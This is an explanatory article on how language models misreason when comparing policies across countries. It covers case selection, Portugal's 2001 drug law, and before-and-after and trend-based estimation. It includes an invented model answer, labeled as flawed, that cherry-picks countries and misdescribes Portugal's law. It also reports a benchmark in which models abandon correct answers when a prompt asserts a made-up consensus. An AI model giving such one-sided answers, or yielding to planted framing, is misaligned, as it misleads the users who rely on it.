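# Reasoning failures in cross-national policy comparisons by language models

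## What a policy comparison between countries has to show

A cross-national policy comparison uses what happened in other countries to judge what a policy does or would do. Campaigners, journalists and ministers often cite the results of another country's sugar tax, minimum wage rise or drug law change as a reason to adopt or reject the same policy at home. People can now also get such comparisons from language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A user who asks whether to adopt a policy may receive a confident reply that rests on two or three foreign examples. Judging whether those examples support the reply involves some fairly old problems in political science and statistics.

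### Why people compare countries

An experiment would be the cleanest way to learn what a policy does. *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method* (Lijphart, 1971) describes the simplest version, in which researchers expose one of two equivalent groups to a stimulus and attribute any difference that follows to it. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects. But political scientists can rarely run experiments, for practical and ethical reasons, and nobody can randomly choose which parliaments will repeal their drug laws.

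With enough cases, statistics can do part of the same job. Lijphart's example is the link between education and political participation. Younger generations have had more schooling than older ones, so to isolate the effect of schooling, a researcher should compare people within the same age group. This works because a survey can cover thousands of people, leaving plenty in each age group. There are far fewer countries to compare. Suppose twelve countries have adopted a policy and four yes-or-no traits might also affect the outcome, such as whether the country is rich or has public health insurance. Those traits sort countries into sixteen groups, which is more than the number of adopters.

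Lijphart summed up the difficulty as "many variables, small number of cases", and called the comparison of a few countries "only a very imperfect substitute" for an experiment. He still thought it worth doing, and advised first studying a few cases closely to form a careful hypothesis, then testing it on as many cases as possible.

Countries may also measure the same outcome differently. The *Portugal Country Drug Report 2019*, from the European Union's drugs agency (EMCDDA), gives Portugal's rate of drug-induced deaths as 4 per million adults in 2017, against a European average of 22. It advises caution with such comparisons because some countries systematically under-report these deaths, and because definitions and registration procedures differ. Some of the gap could therefore come from how deaths are recorded and reported, and the gap alone cannot show what effect any Portuguese law had.

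### The effect of a policy

The effect of a policy on a country is the outcome with the policy minus the outcome that the same country would have had, over the same period, without it. If Y(1) stands for the outcome with the policy and Y(0) for the outcome without it, then

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

For an adopter, meaning a country that introduced the policy, we can observe the outcome with the policy, Y(1). We cannot observe the counterfactual, Y(0), which is the outcome the country would have had without the policy. For a non-adopter, we can observe Y(0) but not Y(1).

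Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote the same difference in slightly different notation and called the obstacle the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference", because nobody can observe both values on the same unit, whether the unit is a pupil, a room or a country. In a hypothetical country, drug deaths fall from 100 in the year before a reform to 80 in the year after. These figures are compatible with very different effects, depending on how many deaths there would have been without the reform. If deaths would have stayed at 100, the effect is −20. If they would have risen to 120, the effect is −40. If they would have fallen to 70 anyway, the effect is +10, meaning the reform led to 10 more deaths even though the total fell.

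Holland explained why people make causal judgments easily in daily life. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because they assume that conditions were stable. They would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. Conditions in a country also change for reasons unrelated to the policy being studied. Oregon decriminalized drug possession in 2021, while fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, was spreading through the American drug supply. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* first linked the policy to more overdose deaths, with some statistical methods giving a significant result. Once the researchers accounted for fentanyl, the link was indistinguishable from zero under every method they tried. Washington State made possession a crime again in July 2021,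 as a misdemeanor, and its overdose death rate then climbed faster. A reader who looked only at before and after would have to blame decriminalization for the deaths in Oregon and its reversal for the deaths in Washington.

Since Y(0) cannot be observed, researchers estimate it, either by assuming that the past is a good guide to what would have happened or by using other units as a stand-in. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2015), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, used other units to estimate how reunification in 1990 affected the West German economy. Their method, synthetic control, replaces the analyst's own choice of comparison countries with a systematic procedure that builds a weighted mix of untreated places to match the treated one before the event. Holland's warning applies to every such solution, because each depends on assumptions that the data cannot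 fully test, but a good comparison can state those assumptions and make them believable.

An effect is also always relative to some alternative, a point that Holland stressed and that people tend to skip in political arguments. If a government decriminalizes drugs and opens new treatment clinics in the same year, "Did it work?" has at least two answers, depending on whether the imagined alternative includes the clinics.

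### An invented answer with three errors

Suppose a user asks a language model, "Should we decriminalize drugs?" The reply below is an invented example.

> Yes. Portugal legalized drugs in 2001, and drug deaths fell in the years that followed. Two other countries that relaxed their drug laws have done well too. The policy therefore works.

It reads smoothly and contains three errors:

- The countries look like handpicked cases, chosen because their outcomes fit the conclusion. All three did well, and the user learns nothing about adopters that did badly.
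- The fall in deaths after 2001 stands in for the effect of the policy. The reply leaves out the pre-trend, the direction in which deaths were already moving before the law changed.
- The policy is mischaracterized. Portugal did not legalize drugs: according to *Mapping novel psychoactive substances policy in the EU*, its law kept use and possession illegal but moved them from criminal justice to administrative procedures.

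Fixing one of these problems would leave the others in place. A reply could describe the Portuguese law perfectly and still rely on three countries that happened to have good results. The reply also makes an unstated step from "it worked there" to "yes, we should". That step is a transfer, the application of a finding from one country or period to another, and it needs its own support even when the foreign finding is sound.

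Decriminalization may still work even though the argument for it in this reply is bad, so a test that graded only the final "yes" or "no" could give the reply full credit.

### How a language model produces such an answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model learns facts from this writing, but also stock examples and habits of argument, so it can repeat a common claim about Portugal whether or not the claim is accurate. Developers then tune the model towards answers that people rate as helpful. Raters can easily see whether an answer is clear and direct, but it is much harder for them to see whether it leaves out a country that doesn't fit its argument, and tuning may do little to correct omissions they miss. Many products also let the model search the web and add the pages it finds to the text it works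 from. Without search or supplied documents, the model answers closed-book, from what it learned in training. Search can correct a wrong date or description of a law, but it can also return ten articles about the same success story.

The country that dominates the training text may matter too. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) compared models on American and Chinese planning scenarios. Models from US developers did 13.6% better on the American scenarios on average, while models from Chinese developers did only 1.7% better on the Chinese ones. The paper attributes this to English-language planning documents, in which American concepts are the default assumptions. That seems plausible, but the comparison covers only seven models, which differ in much besides their training text.

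A prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule, used to give different models or prompts the same test. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) presents a benchmark of 40 real policy evaluations from 11 countries, each with a published finding on the direction of the effect. In one case, a daycare center began to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. Some questions ask for a yes or no; others ask whether the outcome increased, decreased or did not change significantly. Four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers. They were right 80.8% of the time with a plain question, but 57.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. A benchmark score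 therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. Each case concerns a single policy with a known result, so even a perfect score would not show how well a model compares several countries.

### The evidence that exists

No benchmark specifically for cross-national policy comparison seems to exist. Searches of the main computer science preprint server in December 2026 found none in which models judge a policy's effect by comparing countries, though the searches could have missed one published only elsewhere. The evidence has to come from related tests that each cover part of the task.

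*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the most closely related study, compares laws instead of their effects. It presents 385 sets of facts that could arise anywhere and asks what follows under the law of China, California and Germany. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. Models did very well when they had to pick the correct combination of three outcomes from a list, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scoring 98.1%. When models had to choose each place's outcome separately from a pool of candidates, GPT-5.6 got every assignment right in only 43.7% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 86.9%. Retrieved legal texts brought only limited gains on a measure that combined correct answers with correct citations.

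Attaching the right rule to the wrong country is one way to mischaracterize a policy, so this result bears on the Portugal example. It should be read with caution, however, because the format of the matching task may account for part of the drop. Yang and colleagues kept an item only if three models agreed on its answer, and two of those models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are close predecessors of models that then did badly on the task. Another related test, PolicyBench in *PolicyLLM* (2026), covers public policy in the United States and China, but its stated aim is to assess how well models understand policy, not how well they work out what a policy caused.

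Audits of recall test whether models can give correct facts about a particular place. *Place Matters* (2025) gave models legal queries about Los Angeles, London and Sydney and asked them to name a law supporting each answer, to compare how often they invent legal content. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on free-text answers. Someone who asks a model about drug policy gets free text, so the free-text score is more relevant. But it covers only Colombian law, tested with expert-checked questions, so it is weak evidence about a model's knowledge of Portugal.

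Prediction tests give a model a setting and a policy and ask for the direction of the effect. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a cross-national comparison because it also supplies the finding of a related study from another setting. One item pairs a subsidy experiment on insurance in Jiangxi, China, with a subsidized insurance exchange in Massachusetts. Across 19 models, average accuracy was 74.75%, but only 44.27% on items where the two studies had found different results. This is direct evidence about transfer, but it is limited because the researchers chose the foreign example and described it correctly.

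Research-design tests examine whether models can recognize or carry out a sound causal study. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted eleven flaws, one at a time, in a synthetic study of an environmental policy. Their model-based checker caught eight, while a keyword-search program caught two. The result is relevant to the before-and-after error because the checker's tasks included looking for evidence on earlier trends. But the checker followed an eleven-point list written by its designers. A model that can find a missing trend when told to look for one may still leave the trend out when answering an ordinary user.

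Handpicking is harder to detect with tests of this kind. In the benchmarks by He, by Yang and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, the researchers select the places and the model only answers questions about them, so it has no chance to leave a country out. To judge how a model selects countries, researchers need longer answers and someone to read them. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) comes closer to this by adapting an evaluation method from clinical medicine to whole policy recommendations, in this case on social security in China. Researchers can also study the conversations that people have with models, where the user may never have asked for a comparison. Both approaches are slow, and experts can disagree about what makes a good answer. But a reader who knows the subject can list the countries that adopted a policy and see which ones the answer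 left out.

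## Choosing countries and describing their policies

Checking an answer for missing countries requires a rule for which countries belong in it. Political scientists have long argued over that rule, partly because they often have only two or three countries to study. They have also argued over when two laws are similar enough to count as the same policy, and so which countries have adopted it.

### Mill's methods of agreement and difference

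Much of the reasoning goes back to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who set out rules for finding causes by comparing cases in *A System of Logic* (1843). In his method of agreement, an investigator collects cases in which the effect occurred and looks for the one circumstance they share. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) give the example of four students who go to the nurse's office. They ate various other foods, including pizza, a hot dog, french fries and cake, but all four ate the coleslaw, so it is the suspected cause. The example leaves out any students who ate the coleslaw and felt fine.

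In the method of difference, the investigator compares a case where the effect occurred with one where it did not, and the two cases are alike in every respect but one. Mill's example is a man shot through the heart. He was full of life a moment earlier and nothing else had changed, so we conclude that the shot killed him. Mill thought this the stronger method but associated it mainly with experiments, because two cases so alike rarely occur in nature.

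Mill rejected both methods for comparing nations. His example was whether protective tariffs make a country rich. Two nations that differed only in their tariffs would settle the question, but he thought no such pair could exist, even in principle, because a difference in laws has a cause. Some difference in position, interests or opinions led one nation to protect its industries and the other not to, and that difference may also affect their wealth. The same problem arises in drug policy, since a country with a severe heroin problem has more reason than most to rewrite its drug laws.

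The method of agreement also failed, because prosperity has many causes. Several rich nations could have only a tariff in common, and each could still owe its wealth to something else. Mill also considered comparing one protectionist nation with two free-trading ones, each of which shares some of its other advantages. If the protectionist nation has six such advantages and each free trader has a different three of them, the protectionist nation may be the richest because it has all six, even if the tariff adds nothing.

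Mill had little patience with the everyday version of the argument, in which election speakers and members of Parliament claimed that bans on foreign goods must enrich a nation because England had flourished under them. The invented answer about Portugal has the same form. He advised working out what a tariff should do from what we know of human motives, and using comparisons between nations only to check the result.

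### Most-similar and most-different designs

Political scientists kept using Mill's methods but expected less from them. A most-similar design compares countries that have similar backgrounds but differ in the policy, so despite its name it follows Mill's method of difference. A most-different design follows his method of agreement by comparing countries that have little in common apart from the policy and the outcome. Lijphart later recommended choosing a small number of highly comparable countries, because each trait they share is one less possible explanation for a difference in their results.

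Whether two countries count as similar depends on which traits are compared. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, gave an example from research on whether wealth makes countries democratic. They wanted pairs of countries that differed in wealth but were otherwise alike. They used a deliberately crude statistical model, which they called a cartoon, to match countries on the origin of their legal system and the latitude of their capital. The model matched Costa Rica with Benin, and India with Singapore. Both pairs are close on those two traits, but few people would call India and Singapore similar. When a chatbot cites the experience of "a country like yours", it needs a list of traits to justify the phrase, but its reply may never mention them. Synthetic control, introduced in the previous section, at least makes the matching explicit.

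Most-different designs are better for ruling out causes than for establishing them. If drug deaths fell in two very different countries and only one of them had needle exchanges, the comparison shows that deaths can fall without needle exchanges. It is much weaker evidence that a policy both countries share caused the fall.

Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, objected to the whole practice of applying Mill's logic to a handful of cases. It works only under four assumptions, which he considered normally inappropriate for social processes:

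- Causes are deterministic, so they produce their effect every time. If decriminalization lowers deaths in most countries but not all, one failure would wrongly refute it.
- Nobody has made a measurement error. In a comparison of two countries, one miscounted death rate can reverse the result.
- The outcome has a single cause. A new law and a new treatment budget cannot both have lowered deaths.
- Causes do not interact. This rules out a law that helps only where addicts can find a place in treatment.

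An answer based on three foreign examples depends on much the same assumptions, however accurate the model's information about each country is. Better facts about Portugal, for example, would help with measurement error but do very little about the other problems.

### Selecting cases by their outcome

Scholars trying to explain rapid economic growth in poorer countries often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers and unions during the years of fastest growth, and many of these scholars concluded that repressing labor helped the economy. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, pointed out that this conclusion requires information about slow-growing countries, which the studies had left out.

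Geddes scored developing countries on labor repression from 1 (free unions and reasonably frequent legal strikes) to 4 (conditions such as illegal unions or very severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Across the wider sample, slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones. The relationship between repression and growth was slightly negative, and repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth.

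When Geddes looked only at East Asia, the relationship between repression and growth reappeared, and repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. But East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so anyone who chose East Asia had more or less chosen high growth. Geddes argued that people who had looked at a representative sample would probably have reached a different conclusion. She did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a test with two variables leaves out everything else that affects growth.

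Analysts can select years in the same way. The economist Albert Hirschman studied inflation in Chile up to 1961 and suggested that competing groups would eventually see that pushing up prices and wages was futile. Inflation had just fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this; the two low years seemed to be due to one conservative government. Anyone who cites a country's results "since the reform" also has to choose an end year.

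In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a widely used political science textbook, King, Keohane and Verba advise researchers to choose cases by the supposed cause, without regard to the outcome. For a policy comparison, this means listing countries by whether they adopted the policy, before looking at how things went. Choosing this way does not bias the estimate, because each country on the list can still turn out well or badly. King and colleagues say the "most egregious error" is to choose cases in which cause and outcome are already known to fit the hypothesis. In a footnote, they add that this is common in political arguments: "We often select examples that prove our point." Language models are trained on a great deal of political argument, which contains many handpicked cases they could imitate, but that alone doesn't establish how often they do so.

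Selection can also be biased unintentionally. King and colleagues imagined a researcher who wants to explain why opposition movements grew in some Eastern European countries under communism. She knows Czech and Polish, so she studies Czechoslovakia and Poland, both of which had such movements, and concludes that movements grow under lenient regimes. But Hungary, which she left out because she doesn't read Hungarian, had the most lenient regime of all and no large national movement. A model that measurably defaults to certain countries could make a similar mistake.

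Selecting countries by their outcomes can make a policy's effect look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on how the selection works. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, used made-up data to show that keeping only cases with high outcomes can make a cause look weaker. In their example, each extra unit of the cause goes with 0.77 extra units of the outcome in the full data, but with only 0.18 among the high scorers. This happens because the cases kept at low values of the cause are those that scored high with help from other factors, while ordinary cases are dropped. King and colleagues also described the opposite problem. If a policy works better in some countries than in others, studying only the countries where it worked well will overstate its average effect. That seems the greater danger for policy success stories, which often leave out countries that didn't adopt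 the policy and so credit it with the entire improvement.

### Three successes out of ten

A small calculation shows how little a handpicked set of successes is worth. Suppose that ten countries adopt a policy that has no effect at all, and that each has an even chance of improving anyway, independently of the others. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of improvement. In one of them no country improves, in ten exactly one does, and in 45 exactly two do. At least three countries improve in the remaining 968, so

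P(at least three improve) = 968/1,024 ≈ 94.5%

Campaigners for this useless policy can therefore almost always cite three countries where things got better, as can opponents looking for three where they did not. Both are possible in 912 of the 1,024 patterns, or about 89%.

Now suppose someone picks three of the ten countries at random before looking at the results. The chance that all three improved is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. "Three countries that tried this all improved" is therefore much more surprising when the speaker picked the countries without knowing the results.

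To see what the sentence is worth as evidence, compare the useless policy with one that raises each country's chance of improving to 80%.

| What happens | Policy has no effect | Policy raises the chance to 80% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three countries picked at random all improve | 12.5% | 51.2% | 4.1 |
| At least three of the ten improve | 94.5% | 99.99% | 1.06 |

Three successes in randomly chosen countries are about four times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. When the successes are handpicked, they are only 6% more likely, so they should hardly change anyone's mind. Users usually can't tell from the reply how the countries were chosen, because the sentence looks the same either way.

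The calculation treats the countries as independent, but real countries share recessions, pandemics and drug markets. In the extreme case where all ten countries improve together or not at all, both probabilities become 50%. Choosing countries at random then doesn't help, because three countries that improved for the same reason amount to one piece of evidence.

Random selection can also produce unrepresentative samples when the numbers are small. Seawright and Gerring used a computer to draw 500 random samples of five cases from a population whose true average was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample averages were right overall, but their standard deviation was 0.128, compared with 0.009 for samples of a thousand, so many samples of five were quite unrepresentative. For most policies, though, a model doesn't need to sample. If ten countries have adopted a policy, a reply can cover them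 all in one paragraph, with a line on each, before discussing two or three at length. King and colleagues similarly suggested that a book on antipoverty policy in three Indian states could have included a short chapter surveying nearly all the others.

### The case for studying successes

Many political scientists thought these warnings went too far. Geddes had also criticized the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who used the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions to argue that foreign military threats help set off revolutions in countries with certain class and village structures. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries with roughly those structures and found evidence that seemed to count against this argument. She counted eight lost wars, and only one, Bolivia's defeat in 1935, was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without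 a recent defeat.

Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, replied that the criticism holds only if Skocpol meant that threats always lead to revolution. If threats just make revolution more likely, the same data support her. By a rough count, revolution followed one of eight defeats (12.5%), while only two of some sixty other twenty-year periods in the nine countries' histories since independence had revolutions (about 3%). A single revolution, in Bolivia, is weak evidence, but it favors Skocpol. The same issue arises in policy comparisons, where people are quick to treat one country's failure with a policy as refuting the claim that the policy works.

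Collier and Mahoney accepted that selecting cases by their outcomes can mislead even researchers who do not aim to generalize beyond those cases, but they objected to how critics applied the idea. Whether a selection is biased depends on what a study is trying to explain and which countries it makes sense to compare, and careful scholars disagreed about both, even when judging famous books. Collier and Mahoney also discussed within-case analysis, in which researchers look for evidence inside a single country instead of comparing outcomes across several.

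The political scientists Andrew Bennett and Alexander George defended this kind of work in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998). They pointed to research on why democracies rarely fight one another, in which case studies complemented earlier statistical studies. Tracing a mechanism means following the steps between a policy and its supposed result. If decriminalization reduced deaths in a country by getting people into treatment, there should be records of the new system referring people, of clinics admitting them, and of lower death rates among those who stayed. A missing step would count against the explanation even if deaths fell.

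Bennett has described the logic as Bayesian, meaning that researchers start with degrees of belief in several explanations and adjust them according to how strongly each new piece of evidence favors one over another. The ratios in the table above illustrate the same reasoning. On this view, a single case can be informative, particularly one in which a theory seemed least likely to hold. One of Bennett's approaches to generalizing is to carry over a mechanism instead of a result, which is also a more careful form of transfer. A user would learn more from "this worked through treatment referrals, so check whether you have the clinics" than from "this worked in Portugal".

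Geddes herself wrote that studies of positive cases are "ideal for digging into the details" and for suggesting causes, but she denied that they can test the theories they suggest. The two camps therefore disagree less than the tone of the debate implied. A success story can support a claim about how a policy might work if whoever tells it has examined the steps between the policy and the outcome. A model's answer that gives only the policy and the good result includes neither a comparison with other cases nor an account of those steps.

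Seawright and Gerring tried to make deliberate case selection more disciplined by describing seven techniques, each of which starts from a case's position among all the relevant cases.

| Technique | Which cases it picks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Cases that fit a known general pattern | Checking how the pattern comes about |
| Diverse | Cases that span the full range of causes or outcomes | Showing the variety |
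| Extreme | Cases with very high or low values | Open-ended exploration |
| Deviant | Cases that break the pattern | Finding new explanations |
| Influential | Cases that strongly affect a statistical result | Double-checking that result |
| Most similar | Cases alike apart from the cause or outcome of interest | Isolating a cause |
| Most different | Cases that share little except cause and outcome | Ruling out necessary causes |

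A dramatic success story is often an extreme case presented as a typical one. To tell the two apart, the reader has to know how the other countries that adopted the policy did. Seawright and Gerring noted that their case-selection methods are unusable when little is known about the wider population. In simulations by Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), some rules for selecting cases led to valid causal conclusions much more reliably than others.

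Scholars do not always follow this advice either. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, reported that they commonly admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and justifying the choice afterwards. It would be unfair to hold a chatbot to a standard that published research often misses, but a model can easily name the other adopters and explain why it discusses only some of them.

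### When two countries have the same policy

A list of countries that have adopted a policy can be wrong if the policy is poorly defined. In a classic 1970 article, *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, the political scientist Giovanni Sartori warned that as scholars compared more countries, they applied familiar terms to cases the terms didn't really fit, which he called conceptual stretching.

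Sartori explained the problem using a distinction from logic between a term's extension (the things it covers) and its intension (the properties a thing must have to qualify). Terms that require more properties usually cover fewer things. For example, "countries that reduced penalties for drug possession" covers many places but conveys little about each, while "countries that send drug users to a health panel instead of a court" covers very few but conveys more. Either definition is usable if the writer keeps to it. Stretching occurs when a writer applies the narrower term to the longer list, so that readers credit every country with features that only some of them have.

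King and colleagues made a related complaint about researchers who add up figures on mail, trade, tourism and student exchanges, call the total "societal integration", and then write as though they had measured integration directly. They recommended concrete terms wherever possible, arguing that "it is better to be wrong than vague." Policy labels such as "tough on drugs", "the Nordic model" and "liberalization" each stand for a bundle of measures, and a model can use them fluently without making a claim that someone could check.

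A country's laws may also differ from what people experience. When Geddes scored labor repression, she did not give the lowest score to a country where unions and strikes were legal if violence kept workers from using their rights or if strikes rarely happened. If a country's regime changed during her period, she usually scored the more recent one, unless it had held power for less than five years in 1982. Experts could dispute some of these decisions, but because she wrote them down, readers can see what "repression" covers. A comparison of drug laws needs similar decisions about whether police still arrest people and from what date a change in the law counts.

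Governments often pass several measures at once, and the measures may start at different times. Oregon replaced criminal penalties for drug possession with a $100 fine that people could avoid by completing a health screening by telephone. The fine took effect in February 2021, but much of the treatment money voters approved with it did not reach providers until 2022. An evaluation that starts in early 2021 therefore includes a period when Oregon had lighter penalties but lacked most of the new services. Oregon and Portugal both "decriminalized drugs", but Oregon's fine and telephone screening differ considerably from Portugal's hearings before a panel.

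### Portugal's 2001 law

Portugal's parliament passed the reform in 2000 as Law 30/2000, and it took effect on 1 July 2001. The move from criminal to administrative procedures applied to buying, possessing and using any illegal drug for personal consumption, including heroin and cocaine. Police could still stop people and confiscate what they found.

Portugal's law decriminalised possession of up to the amount an average user would consume in ten days. Official tables put that at 1 gram of heroin, 2 grams of cocaine or 25 grams of herbal cannabis. Selling drugs remained a crime, as did growing them, even for personal use. Anyone who held more than ten days' supply could face criminal charges. Since a 2023 amendment, holding more than that is evidence of trafficking but not proof, so a description that was correct in 2010 may now be wrong.

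Police refer people caught with smaller amounts to a regional Commission for the Dissuasion of Drug Addiction. Each commission has three members, with backgrounds in fields such as law, medicine, psychology and social work, who consider whether the person is dependent on drugs. The commission cannot force anyone into treatment, but it can suspend the case if a dependent user agrees to treatment, or if someone who is not dependent appears for the first time. It can also fine people who are not dependent and impose other penalties, such as a ban on visiting certain places.

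The law was part of a larger program. In 1999 the government had adopted a national drug strategy that aimed to double public investment in the area over five years, and the government expanded treatment and services such as needle exchange. So a comparison of Portugal before and after 2001 covers at least a change in penalties, a new referral system and more money for treatment. The change in penalties may have been smaller in practice than on paper, because Portuguese courts had rarely imprisoned people just for using drugs.

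The claim that Portugal "legalized" drugs can mislead readers about the effects of its policy. Legalization normally means that people can lawfully produce and sell a product, as with alcohol. It could reduce deaths by letting buyers know the strength of what they take, or by replacing dealers with licensed shops. Neither happened in Portugal, where heroin users went on buying from criminals. If deaths fell because more people entered treatment, a reader who believes Portugal legalized drugs will wrongly credit legal sale, and may support licensed heroin shops as a result.

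Calling Portugal a legalizer also changes the list of countries. It then seems natural to group Portugal with places that license cannabis shops, and the answer appears to show several independent successes for one policy when it actually covers different policies for different drugs. A milder error, such as calling Portugal's commissions "drug courts", would distort the list less but would still hide the fact that the reform took these cases away from the courts.

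Under Mill's principle of elimination, something that was absent when a result occurred cannot have caused the result in that case. Legal heroin sales were absent from Portugal throughout, so they cannot have lowered deaths there.

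## Before-and-after evidence and how to build a counterfactual

Someone who has listed every adopter and described each law correctly still has to estimate what would have happened in each country without its law. The usual shortcut is to use a country's own past as the counterfactual, as the invented answer about Portugal did by citing the fall in deaths after 2001.

### A fall that was already under way

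Suppose a country has 20 drug deaths per million people in year 1, and the rate falls by 1 each year until it reaches 11 in year 10. A new law takes effect at the start of year 6.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Law in force | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

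The rate averages 18 before the law and 13 after it, a fall of 5, or 28%. But a straight line through the first five years predicts all five later values exactly, so if that trend would have continued without the law, the law had no effect on the rate.

But the country may have run out of easy improvements, and the rate might have stayed at 16 without the law, in which case the law lowered it by 3 on average. Choosing between these two assumptions requires other information, such as why deaths were falling before the law. The minister's figure depends on a third assumption, that the rate would have gone back up to 18 and stayed there, which few people would defend if it were stated explicitly.

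### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series turns the straight-line argument into an equation. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend the design for policies that begin at a clearly defined time. The usual equation is

Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T0)·D_t

Y_t is the outcome in year t, and T0 is the year the policy starts, here year 6. D_t is 0 before the policy and 1 from T0 onwards. The other four terms are numbers to estimate from the data:

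- b0 is the level at time zero, one year before the data begin. In the example it is 21.
- b1 is the yearly change before the policy, or the pre-trend. Here it is −1.
- b2 is the sudden change in level when the policy starts. Here it is 0.
- b3 is the change in slope afterwards. Here it is also 0.

For year 8 the equation gives 21 − 8 + 0 + 0 = 13, which matches the table.

Suppose a second country has the same first five years, but its rate then runs 13, 11.5, 10, 8.5 and 7. Here b2 is −2 and b3 is −0.5, so the rate immediately drops 2 points below the earlier trend and then falls half a point faster each year than before. Comparing averages suggests a fall of 8, from 18 to 10. Measured against the earlier trend, the effect averages −3 and reaches −4 by year 10. In a third country, the rate stops falling and stays at 15 after the law. Its average still drops from 18 to 15, which looks like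 success, but by year 10 the rate is 4 points higher than it would have been on the earlier trend.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues published a correction in 2020 because the last term of their original equation multiplied b3 by t instead of by t − T0, which could lead readers to misinterpret the estimates. In the second country, the original equation would give b2 as +1, so a reader could report an immediate rise when there was an immediate drop of 2.

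Real data are noisier than this, and the method needs enough points on each side to tell a change in trend from chance. With only two years of data before the policy, a straight line fits perfectly whether or not the trend was steady. Neighboring years also tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation. Ten such years contain less information than ten independent measurements, and an analyst who ignores this will usually be too confident. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* describes adjusting for autocorrelation as usually necessary. The choice of adjustment also matters. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed 190 published series in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* and found that pairs of methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4% to 25% of cases.

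Another event at the same time can ruin a before-and-after comparison. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* studied chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, which began offering a second vaccine dose in July 2014. Monthly cases had been rising by 0.015 per 100,000 people, and they dropped by 0.754 when the program began. A further drop of 1.363 coincided with pandemic measures in January 2020. The researchers could include separate terms for the pandemic in their equation because it came more than five years after the second dose was introduced. If both had started in the same month, the city's figures alone could not have separated their effects. The effects of Portugal's new drug law and its expanded treatment program are hard to separate for much the same reason.

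The analyst also has to choose a shape for the earlier trend. If a death rate of 20 is assumed to fall by 1 a year, it reaches zero after 20 years and then turns negative, which is impossible. Assuming a constant percentage fall avoids this but predicts a slower decline. *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy*, a teaching page, applies several methods to the same data on cigarette sales in California, where voters raised the tobacco tax in 1988. One interrupted time series, which projected a growth trend, gave an effect of −28.3 packs per person a year. Another, which forecast each value from recent ones, gave +4.5. A language model could cite either estimate as one that "accounted for earlier trends".

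### Laws passed after a crisis

Governments often act after an unusually bad year, and unusually bad years tend to be followed by better ones. This is regression to the mean. If a rate varies around a stable average and r is the correlation between one year and the next, then

expected rate next year = average + r × (this year's rate − average)

If a country's rate averages 10, rises to 16 in a crisis year, and has a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next, the expected rate the following year is 13, a fall of 3 without any policy. A law passed during the crisis will therefore probably look successful even if nobody enforces it.

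Fitting a trend can make this worse. Suppose the rate is 10 for four years, jumps to 15 in the fifth, then returns to 10 and stays there from year 6, when a law that has no effect comes into force. The best straight line through the first five years rises by 1 a year and predicts 14 in year 6 and 18 in year 10. Measured against that line, the law seems to have lowered the rate by 4 in year 6 and by 8 in year 10. A longer series would help, because one bad year out of twenty barely tilts the line. Refitting the line without the crisis year would also help as a check.

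### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences uses places without the policy to estimate what would have happened with no change in law:

effect = (change in the adopter) − (change in the non-adopter)

Suppose the rate in the first example falls from 18 to 13 while the rate in a neighboring country without the law falls from 15 to 11. The estimated effect of the law is −5 − (−4) = −1. This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law the adopter's rate would have changed by as much as its neighbor's. The two countries don't need to start at the same level.

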